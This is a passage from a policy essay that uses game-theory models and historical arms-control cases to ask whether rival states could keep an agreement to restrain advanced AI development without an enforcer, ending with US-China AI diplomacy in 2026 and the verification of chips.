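If cheating stays hidden for four periods, the weight must be at least the fourth root of 0.5, which is about 0.84. A rival with a weight of 0.9 would still keep the agreement if it could hide cheating for six periods, but not for seven.

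So far, the worst that can happen to the honest rival is a few bad periods. Superintelligence might instead let a cheat win for good. Suppose that cheating brings 5 now, and then has a chance w of bringing 5 a period for ever. Otherwise cooperation ends, and the cheat gets 1 a period. With a weight of 0.9, a point in every period from the next one onward is worth 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 points now. Cheating is therefore worth

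5 + 9 × [5w + (1 - w)] = 14 + 36w,

while holding back is worth 3 / 0.1 = 30. Cooperation survives only if 14 + 36w ≤ 30, so w must be below about 44%. More patience barely helps. Even a rival that cared about the distant future as much as the present would cheat if w were above 50%, because a better-than-even gamble between 5 and 1 for ever beats a certain 3. If the cheating also stayed hidden for four periods before the outcome was decided, the limit would fall from 44% to 24%.

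In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill acknowledges that a country might break a promise to go slowly, hoping to leap ahead before its rival found out. But he thinks spying would make this very hard to hide, so the United States and China face a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperation is much easier than in a one-off one. He imagines the United States limiting how much new power generation it builds each year and China doing the same in return.

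His argument shows that k is small. But if each period is a year and governments have a weight of 0.9, cooperation in the ordinary dilemma can already survive six years of hidden cheating. The greater danger is a high w, and detection lowers w only if the other country can respond in time. Power stations take years to build, so a country that sees its rival start construction can start building too. MacAskill's claim is convincing in that case, but much less so for an intelligence explosion driven by better software on existing chips, because that might produce a decisive lead within months.

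Faster checks would help with software too. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that if countries could verify compliance almost in real time, a country that cheated would have only hours to achieve something decisive.

### Whether racing is really tempting

The calculation assumes that a country benefits from cheating successfully. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superintelligence is so dangerous to its builders that the race is a "trust dilemma", in which each country prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to. In the table, this would mean replacing the 5 with a number below 3. Neither country would then gain by switching alone, whether both were holding back or both were racing.

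In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always develop AI safely earn 59 each over the whole race. If both always develop unsafely, each earns 68 multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. Both therefore do better under mutual safety if the risk of disaster is above about 13%, although unsafe development is still more tempting in each round.

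The risk of disaster may deter the country that is behind in a race less than it deters the leader. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) derives a formula for how bad a disaster must seem before self-interest leads a country to join a moratorium. Suppose that the loser of the race gets nothing, that racing doubles a country's odds of winning but gives the winner a 10% chance of disaster, and that the leader has a 70% chance of winning if neither side races. Then the leader will pause if it thinks disaster is at least half as bad as victory is good, but its rival will pause only if it thinks disaster is at least two and a half times as bad as victory is good.

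These models make a voluntary halt look more plausible than the ordinary dilemma does, but they depend on what governments believe. A leader who thinks the engineers can control superintelligence still expects the payoff of 5 shown in the table.

### How long a pause could hold

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two countries, one six months ahead of the other. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one advances secretly and the other does not respond in time, the cheater gets 3.2 and the other country gets 0.6. If the other country finds out in time, it restarts its own program and both get 1.0.

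A government that cheats and faces a probability p of timely discovery can expect a payoff of 3.2 - 2.2p, which is no better than pausing if p is at least 32%. Inspections can therefore deter a calculating government without being very reliable. But if p were 32%, a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. If nobody could reverse the breach, the other side would want a much higher chance of discovery than deterrence alone requires.

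The agreement also becomes harder to keep over time. In Gan's main example, both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret program would progress faster the later it started. The country behind would need 12 months to catch up if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started a year later and 5.7 months if it started after two years. As the time to respond shrinks, deterrence needs more monitoring, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the countries gain by cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts.

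Evenly matched rivals have even less time to respond. If the country behind had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and at the original monitoring cost no agreement would hold. One remedy is to freeze the number of chips as well as the research, because growth in that number shortens the time to respond. MacAskill's suggested limit on how many chips countries build each year would therefore help even if nobody could check what the chips were doing.

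The belief that a race would be suicidal may keep a country from cheating, but it may also keep it from punishing a rival that does not share the belief. In a version of the model where a race at the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would rather let its rival get ahead than join the race. Its threat to restart is therefore not credible, and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. The threat becomes credible after about six months, once safety research has made a race less dangerous.

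### When power shifts quickly

Agreements can fail even if neither side has secrets. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) describes two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a duel, although each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't help them, because whoever is betrayed may not live to retaliate. They face a commitment problem, meaning that both would accept a binding deal but have no way to make one.

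Suppose, as in Fearon's model of a first strike, that two states dispute something worth 100 and that fighting would cost each of them 10. State A has a 70% chance of winning if it attacks first, but only a 40% chance if B does. A can expect 70 - 10 = 60 from attacking, so it needs at least 60 to stay at peace. B can expect 60 - 10 = 50 from attacking, so it needs at least 50. They have only 100 to divide, so under any peaceful division at least one of them would do better by attacking. If fighting cost each of them 20, they would need only 50 and 40, and could agree. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage this large has often caused war by itself. He notes that even in July 1914, leaders did not think that such an advantage made war unavoidable.

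He thinks wars to stop a rising rival are more common. A declining state may attack because it fears the terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not expect the rival to attack. The rival could promise to be generous later, but by then it would have no reason to keep the promise.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the same mechanism lies behind both kinds of war. Bargaining breaks down if power shifts in one period by more than the surplus from peace, meaning what remains to divide after each side gets as much as it could expect from fighting. For very patient states, if war destroys a share c of what is at stake, the declining state prefers to fight when its rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than

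c / (1 - c).

If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough to make it worthwhile, but no rise is large enough if war would destroy half or more. A nuclear war would surely destroy more than half, so under the model there is little reason to start one to stop a rival's AI project. Sabotage is more worrying because it could be less destructive. If it could settle the matter while destroying only 5% of what is at stake, a rise of just over 5 points would make it worthwhile.

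*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and concludes that commitment problems create a significant risk of war before one state completes it. MacAskill hopes that the leader could prevent this by promising to share the benefits, because 80% of an enormous gain is better than an 80% chance of all of it. But as with a coalition's promise to hand back its power, it is hard to ensure that the leader keeps its word after winning. Fearon's account suggests that a better remedy is for the rising state to give up some of the sources of its new strength. For example, the leader could give its rival chips or a share of control before building superintelligence.

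### The price of proving compliance

Inspections can expose cheating, but they can also reveal too much. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model a state that might arm and another that wants to monitor it. In their model, a deal requires the inspected state to be open enough for the inspector to notice cheating, but not so open that the inspector learns how to attack it or win an arms race.

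If inspections revealed only whether each side was complying, the two states in the model could always make a deal, however tempting the weapon. They could make inspections thorough enough for each to detect any violation at once and respond as it would have without a deal, so the deal would leave neither side weaker. This assumes that a country can resume its own program immediately, but a paused AI laboratory might need weeks or months.

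In practice, inspections also reveal secrets unrelated to the agreement. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors in the 1990s largely because it feared that the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it still had banned weapons to hide. The trade-off between detecting violations and protecting other secrets is worst for weapons that are small, quick to make, easy to mistake for civilian goods, or kept near other secrets. A ban on producing plutonium is easier to inspect than a ban on turning it into bombs, because reactors and processing plants are large and few, while the bombs could be made at many military bases.

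AI has features of both. The largest data centers are also big and few, so counting them reveals little, but checking what runs inside them could expose military plans, trade secrets and weak points in a country's computer security. An agreement that limits chips or buildings should therefore be easier to keep than one that limits how countries use them, unless technical checks can prove compliance without revealing anything else.

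### A race to be first

Without an agreement, rivals may also cut back on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 - s. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

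If no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance but also makes disaster more likely if it wins. These effects balance at s = μ / (en), or at full safety if that number is above 1. Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity, and rises when capability matters more. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas for the three levels of information give the following chances of disaster.

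| Number of teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information increases the risk because teams that know they are close have more reason to cut corners. Additional teams usually increase it too, but they can lower it when teams know only their own capability. In that case the weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are many teams. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2% to 0.5%. Halving enmity in the table's example of five teams that know nothing would reduce the risk from 60% to 20%.

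Rivals in a repeated dilemma need to know whether the other is keeping its promise, but not how close it is to superintelligence. The finding on information therefore need not conflict with the case for inspections. But if inspectors learn both and the agreement then collapses, the race that follows could be more dangerous than if they had never visited. The model leaves out agreements, so we cannot use it to judge whether the extra stability from inspections is worth this risk.

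### What helps, and when it stops helping

The political scientist Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that cooperation can continue after the dominant power that built it declines. International institutions remain useful to their members because they make it easier to negotiate new deals and see who keeps promises, and they give governments a reputation to protect. This is encouraging for a leading coalition that plans to hand back its power, since its rules might outlast its dominance. But reputation restrains a government only if it will need partners later, and a country with a decisive strategic advantage might not need any.

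The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that manage shared resources themselves. Dasdan summarizes the conditions she found helpful: small groups, clear boundaries, the capacity to monitor, and graduated sanctions, which start mild and get harsher with repeated offenses. In Assadi's example, the fishers of Alanya limited the number of licenses and assigned fishing spots by lot. Each day they moved over by one spot, so everyone got a turn at the best ones and had a reason to notice anyone in the wrong place.

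Graduated sanctions protect an agreement from mistakes. If inspectors wrongly report a violation in 5% of periods, and every report ends cooperation for good, the agreement has only a 36% chance of lasting 20 periods. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a milder punishment can be enough to deter cheating. If each period counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, a cheat who gains 2 now and loses 2 in each of the next two periods loses 2 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.81 = 3.42 in present value, which is more than the gain.

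Lenient punishment deters less when cheating could win the decisive prize. If a would-be cheat faces only two periods of punishment before cooperation resumes, it will hold back only while w is below about 7%, compared with 44% when punishment lasts forever. Ostrom's fishers could be lenient because stealing a day's catch did not end the fishery. Where one breach could be irreversible, a mild response to the first offense may leave nobody able to punish a second.

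Gan cites work by Robert Axelrod and Keohane showing that cooperation is also easier among fewer players. If each party has an independent 2% chance of breaking the agreement in any year, two parties have a 67% chance of getting through ten years without a breach, while twenty parties have a chance below 2%. But over a century, the chance for two parties also falls below 2%, so having few parties would not by itself protect a long reflection from a breach that ended it.

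Assadi also discusses having countries deposit money that they lose if they break an agreement. Suppose a cheat loses its deposit in the next period unless it wins. With a weight of 0.9, the deposit would have to be worth about 16 points, or five periods of cooperation, if w is 60%, and about 182 points, or sixty periods, if w is 90%. Deposits could make ordinary promises more reliable, but a country that expects to dominate everyone else has little reason to fear losing one.

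### Conditions for a stable agreement

The following conditions make it more likely that rivals will keep an agreement without an enforcer.

| Condition | What to check in a particular case |
|---|---|
| Both sides prefer mutual restraint to an open race | Whether their leaders believed this, and not only outside experts |
| The future matters to them | Whether they expected to keep dealing with each other, with no known final round |
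| They can discover cheating and respond before it pays off | How long a secret program would need, compared with the time to notice it and act |
| One breach cannot settle the contest | Whether the honest side could recover from the worst likely violation |
| The threatened response is credible | Whether carrying it out would hurt the punisher more than letting the breach pass |
| Power shifts slowly | How much either side's position could change before they could renegotiate |
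| Inspections reveal little except compliance | Whether inspectors could avoid military secrets, or outsiders could check from a distance |
| Few parties matter | Whether anyone outside the agreement could take the forbidden step |
| Mistakes do not end the agreement | Whether the parties had a way to settle false alarms and small violations |

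## What past restraint among rival states shows

Game theory can show when an agreement between rivals would hold, but not how often governments meet those conditions. Since 1945, governments have tried to restrict nuclear and biological weapons, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and gene edits that children would inherit. The results depended on how tempting the technology was, who could detect a breach, and who could punish one.

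### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. Its representative, Bernard Baruch, presented the terms to a twelve-member United Nations commission. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that made dangerous amounts of bomb material, and license and inspect all other atomic work. Only the authority would be allowed to research atomic explosives. Baruch wanted it to know more about them than any government did, because otherwise its inspectors might not recognize a weapons project.

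This would have made detection fairly simple. If only the authority could legally run a dangerous plant, anybody else's plant would be a breach, whatever its owner said it was for. But Baruch thought a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He therefore wanted swift punishment, and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it.

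Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban the bomb and destroy all existing ones within three months of ratifying the ban. The permanent members would keep their vetoes. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the control system was working, so the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and laboratories while its rival still had the bomb. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to disarm before it could check whether anyone else was building bombs. The United States was also bringing its soldiers home from Europe while Soviet troops stayed, and according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office, it would not give up its atomic deterrent without adequate controls.

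Both sides gave some ground. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables in which Stalin approved permanent inspections, but only within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. Baruch wanted an immediate decision, but Time magazine reported that only Australia and Brazil still supported him on this. Britain, Canada and the Netherlands were unhappy with American inflexibility, and he accepted a Canadian amendment that sent the report back to a committee. On December 30 the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported from the meeting that the approved text included the ban on vetoes. The plan never took effect because the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council.

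A more flexible American offer would probably have failed too. Stalin had started a crash program to build the bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

The United States did not use its four-year monopoly on nuclear weapons to stop the Soviet program by force. It had only about nine bombs in 1946, too few to be sure of winning a war. The bomb gave the United States a great advantage but not a decisive one, and the two rivals still couldn't agree to give up the bomb.

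### Nine nuclear powers instead of twenty

In 1963 President Kennedy said that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. In late 2026 nine countries have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, most other countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons. In return they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognizes have promised to work toward disarmament. International inspectors check that nobody diverts civilian material to weapons.

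Gavin (2019), in *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age*, writes that newer research shows how far the United States went to stop both friends and enemies from getting the bomb. He writes that this research has done much to undermine the once common view that this "grand bargain" kept the number of nuclear powers small. *Strategies of Inhibition* (Gavin, 2015) covers the American methods, which included alliances, security guarantees, sanctions and preventive military action as well as treaties.

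According to *The End of Inhibition* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023), the United States coerced or persuaded West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan to abandon their nuclear programs. After the Cold War, it persuaded Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to give up the Soviet weapons on their territory. It failed to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan, but made deals with them to keep their arsenals out of sight. Protection alone may not have been enough to restrain West Germany. In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy concludes from the record of 1954 to 1969 that a protector may also have to threaten to abandon its ally.

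The Soviet Union helped with enforcement. In a 2015 paper, Coe and Vaynman argued that the superpowers cooperated to share the burden and to keep either from exploiting the other's restraint. *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017) collects historians' responses to this paper and to Gavin's article. One of the historians, Leopoldo Nuti, thinks such work exaggerates how consistent the policy was, because both superpowers put other strategic aims first when they had to choose. For example, Jimmy Carter's defense secretary, Harold Brown, said of the American objection to Pakistan's nuclear program that "we will now set that aside for the time being."

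Pressure probably explains most of the hard cases, in which a country had the skill and a strong motive to build a bomb, but it explains less about the many countries that never tried. Argentina and Brazil had competing nuclear programs until the late 1980s. In 1991 they created a joint agency through which each country's inspectors check the other's nuclear sites, though the agency cannot punish anyone. The United States had restricted nuclear exports to both countries, but they had also recently returned to civilian rule and had no serious quarrel with each other. Their arrangement is the closest case in nuclear history to mutual restraint among equals, and neither side had much to gain by cheating.

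American pressure may also be weakening. Anderson and colleagues cite an index of the resources that states need to win a conventional war. Between 1989 and 2016, the American share of the world total fell from 15% to 13%, while China's rose from 11% to 23%. Of 33 foreign-built power reactors begun since 2000, the United States supplied four, and China and Russia supplied nineteen. In 2014 Vietnam would give the United States only a non-binding statement that it intended not to enrich uranium, because Japan and Russia would sell it reactors with fewer conditions. If the number of nuclear powers has stayed small because one country is dominant, it may rise when that dominance ends.

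### Iran

In 2015 Iran accepted close inspections and limits on uranium enrichment in exchange for relief from sanctions. Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that it was keeping to the limits. The United States, the deal's enforcer, nevertheless broke it in 2018 by leaving and restoring its sanctions, and nobody could punish it. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year.

By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's rule of thumb, that is enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Israel and the United States bombed the enrichment plants that month. Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors, who could no longer confirm where the uranium was. The attacks destroyed much of the equipment but made it harder to detect whatever Iran did next.

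Force did not settle the dispute quickly. In *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin's Summit*, Cole (November 2026) wrote that an Iran war had worsened a rise in world energy prices.

### The end of New START

American and Russian arms limits are a better test of restraint without an enforcer, since nobody could force either country to comply. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads. Each could watch the other by satellite, make up to 18 inspections a year, and respond to cheating by building more weapons. Neither had much reason to cheat, because a country that secretly deployed 155 extra warheads, 10% over the limit, still could not have attacked without suffering a devastating reply.

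Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would respect the treaty's limits. As far as the United States could tell, Russia stayed within or close to them. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

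Those six months passed without a new agreement. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, but that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

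Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) report in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen in November and reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war. The three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no date, and they made no commitments on arms control. Putin said afterward that nobody would be forced to comply with the summit's decisions. China has long resisted formal talks because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries' arsenals.

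New START failed because relations between the United States and Russia collapsed and a two-country agreement became less valuable to the United States as China grew stronger, not because large-scale cheating was discovered. As in the American union Deudney describes, mutual restraint can fail because the balance of power shifts, even if both parties keep their promises.

### A treaty without inspections

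The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The United States had already given up biological weapons in 1969. President Nixon's advisers saw little need for them in a country with nuclear weapons, and feared that biological weapons would give weaker states a cheap means of mass destruction. The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention but then expanded its program, partly through a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. The program eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

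In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States suspected a weapons accident, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and no outsider could inspect the site. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons program only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the program in 1992.

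The main secret stayed hidden for 14 years after the convention took effect. With the payoffs in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a government would have to value next year at least 95% as much as this year to resist cheating that stayed hidden for that long. Suspicion was another reason to cheat. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist, later wrote that he had believed the United States was cheating too, until he visited American sites in 1991 and found no sign of it. Inspections could have exposed the Soviet program and removed one of the reasons for it.

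Inspections have been hard to arrange. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in 1992 to visit one another's sites, but the arrangement broke down within a few years. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for all members, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose military and commercial secrets. This is the trade-off in Coe and Vaynman's model, and it is especially severe in biology because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same equipment.

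The Biological Weapons Convention survived a huge breach mostly because the Soviet Union gained nothing by breaking it. It never used the weapons in war, and they did not save it from collapse. If a secret program had produced a decisive advantage in its fourteenth year, nobody could have responded.

### The Montreal Protocol and the missing CFC-11

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and nearly all production has ended. Members may not trade these chemicals with non-members, so a country that stayed out would lose customers and suppliers. Poorer countries also got extra time and money to switch to substitutes.

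The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), credits the trade penalties with much of this success. A country has little reason to fear them while few others have joined, but once most have joined, staying out is expensive. The threat is also credible, because members lose little by carrying it out.

The protocol was not a hard test of restraint, though. American officials estimated in the 1980s that the cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion over the long run. They put the benefits, from preventing skin cancer and other harm, at about $1.4 trillion even if no other country acted. In terms of the earlier payoff table, the United States did better by holding back regardless of what its rivals did.

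Individual factories, however, had a reason to use CFC-11, because it was a cheap way to make insulating foam. Worldwide production was supposed to have ended by 2010. In 2018 Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling more slowly than it should have. They calculated that yearly emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, since 2012. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam companies that admitted using the chemical. In 2019 Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about 7,000 tonnes a year of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

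The Chinese government inspected factories and punished offenders. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, close to the average before the increase began. The cheating had gone on for about six years before anyone published evidence of it, but it did little lasting damage because the ozone layer responds slowly.

Outsiders could detect the breach without entering China because the gas drifted across its borders. They did not have to punish China, because its government had no stake in protecting a few foam makers and had the police to stop them. A secret AI project would release no gas for outsiders to detect, and the government that would need to stop it might be the one running it.

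### Gene-edited children

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Any children they have could inherit the changes. A third edited child was born in 2019. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison.

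*Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis et al., 2020) found that 75 of the 96 countries with a policy on pregnancies from genome-edited embryos prohibited them, a few with exceptions, and that none expressly permitted them. The United States blocks them indirectly, because Congress does not let the Food and Drug Administration consider applications.

The temptation to create gene-edited babies has been modest, because couples who carry a genetic disease can usually avoid passing it on by screening their embryos, and no government expected edited babies to help it win a war. But nobody systematically looks for breaches. The world learned about the edited twins because a journalist found He Jiankui's clinical trial documents and He then announced the result himself.

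Investors have since become interested in embryo editing. In 2025 a startup called Preventive raised about $30 million to study it, with backers including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive had looked for countries where the work would be legal, such as the United Arab Emirates. Another company, Manhattan Genomics, also wants to correct inherited diseases in embryos. Both companies said they would study safety first. The same year, three professional societies for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium.

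A company that wants to create gene-edited children needs only one country to allow it, so national bans are vulnerable to the unilateralist's curse. But a few such children would not close off humanity's future, and other countries could keep their bans.

### Which cases had no enforcer

| Case | Temptation to cheat | Who could detect a breach | Who could punish it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
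| Baruch Plan (1946) | Very high | The proposed authority | The United Nations, without a veto | Never took effect |
| Nuclear non-proliferation | High for some countries | Inspectors and intelligence agencies | Mainly the United States | Nine nuclear powers |
| Argentina and Brazil (1991) | Low | Each other's inspectors | Each other, and foreign suppliers | Still in force |
| New START (2011–2026) | Low | Each side | Each side, by building more weapons | Limits roughly held, then expired |
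| Biological Weapons Convention | Moderate | Spies and defectors | Nobody in practice | A large secret Soviet program |
| Montreal Protocol | Low for countries, higher for some factories | Outside scientists | Trading partners, and each government at home | Near-complete phase-out, with one large breach reversed |
| Heritable gene editing | Low for countries, higher for some scientists and companies | Nobody reliably | National courts | One known experiment, then new companies |

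Only New START and the Biological Weapons Convention had no enforcer. Argentina and Brazil came close to having none, although both depended on foreign suppliers. New START kept the United States and Russia roughly within its limits for 15 years, but one of the Biological Weapons Convention's main signatories violated it from the start.

The Montreal Protocol was enforced without concentrated power, because many countries could each refuse to trade. It is the best evidence among these cases against the dilemma's fourth premise. Bans on gene editing also need no world authority, but each relies on a government with full control of its own territory. Non-proliferation had an enforcer for weaker countries but none for the superpowers, and the same would be true of MIRI's proposed AI treaty.

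Rival states restrained themselves without an enforcer when cheating would have gained them little. None of these agreements kept rivals away from a technology that either side expected to be decisive. The closest attempt, in 1946, included a powerful enforcer that the Soviet Union rejected.

### Attempts to count cases of restraint

A handful of famous cases may not be typical, so some researchers have tried to collect more. The research group AI Impacts looks for "resisted technological temptations", technologies that people seemed to have good reason to pursue but did not. Its examples include geoengineering and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas studies restraint over strategically valuable technologies, both by countries that gave one up alone and by groups that coordinated to stop its spread. These collections are good evidence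 against the claim that people always build whatever they can.

These cases are weaker evidence about how often restraint succeeds, because it is hard to know what to count. A list can miss successes, since a technology that nobody pursued may leave few records. It can also include technologies that people abandoned because they worked badly or cost too much, which are little evidence that people can resist a tempting technology. Many of AI Impacts' cases involve regulation or public opinion within a country, with no rival that stood to gain.

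A list of successful cases of restraint can also be wrong because states break agreements in secret. A researcher who made such a list in 1985 might well have included the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union was secretly violating. Some cases that look like successes today may be undiscovered failures, and others may only be delays.

Even a long and well-documented record leaves a lot of uncertainty. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If the chance of nuclear use had been 3.6% every year, there would still have been about a 5% chance of going 81 years without it. The record alone therefore cannot firmly rule out a yearly risk that high, and at 3.6% a year the chance of getting through another century would be below 3%. The record is also subject to survivorship bias, because nobody would be left to compile it if a failure had killed everyone.

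### Restraint over AI in late 2026

The United States and China agreed to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former officials valued the talks for insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That might give China a reason to reveal less. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that in September the two governments were considering a warning system for AI incidents that threatened national security, despite American accusations that Chinese companies had stolen AI technology.

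Later that month, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they established a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

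According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Renshaw and Hunnicutt's long report on the same summit mentions no such agreement, so it is unclear how much the leaders settled. BigGo Finance also reports that the United States had tightened restrictions on AI chip exports just before the summit.

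An incident channel could prevent a misunderstanding, as the hotline set up between Washington and Moscow after the Cuban missile crisis was meant to do. But it would not limit what either country builds, so there would be no violation to detect or punish. The temptation to build is very high because many people in both countries expect AI to determine who leads the world.

Six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord with the White House on September 29. In December 2026 Reuters reported, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that they had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Auditors could make broken promises easier to detect. The accord has no binding penalties, but the companies operate under a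 government that could impose some, whereas two rival states do not. The accord does not cover Chinese developers.

Anthropic has also held back voluntarily, though no competitor had to do the same. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

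In December 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research during the delay, and its competitors continue theirs. If all the leading developers stopped large training runs for the same six weeks, the postponement would presumably be longer, but each would need a way to know that the others had stopped.

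## How much surveillance does enforcement need?

Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon would enforce limits on dangerous technology by watching everybody. When a dangerous project needs something scarce and visible, inspectors can watch that instead and ignore most people. As such projects come to need it less, inspectors have to watch more people, and more closely.

### Plutonium, DNA and chips

| | Fissile material | Synthetic DNA | Advanced AI chips |
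|---|---|---|---|
| What a dangerous project needs | Kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Fragments that fit in an envelope, plus skill | For the largest models, thousands of chips for months |
| Who can make it | Mostly governments with large plants | Many companies, and laboratories with their own machines | A handful of companies |
| How the need changes | Very little | The skill and cost required are falling | Better algorithms reduce it every year |
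| Whom inspectors must watch | Reactors and processing plants | Every supplier and its customers | Chipmakers and large data centers, for now |

A nuclear bomb requires a minimum amount of fissile material, which better design can't reduce much. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can therefore concentrate on known sites. They visit buildings during construction to rule out hidden rooms and pipes, and install cameras that show whether anyone has tampered with them. Even so, the agency has often learned of violations from national governments, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

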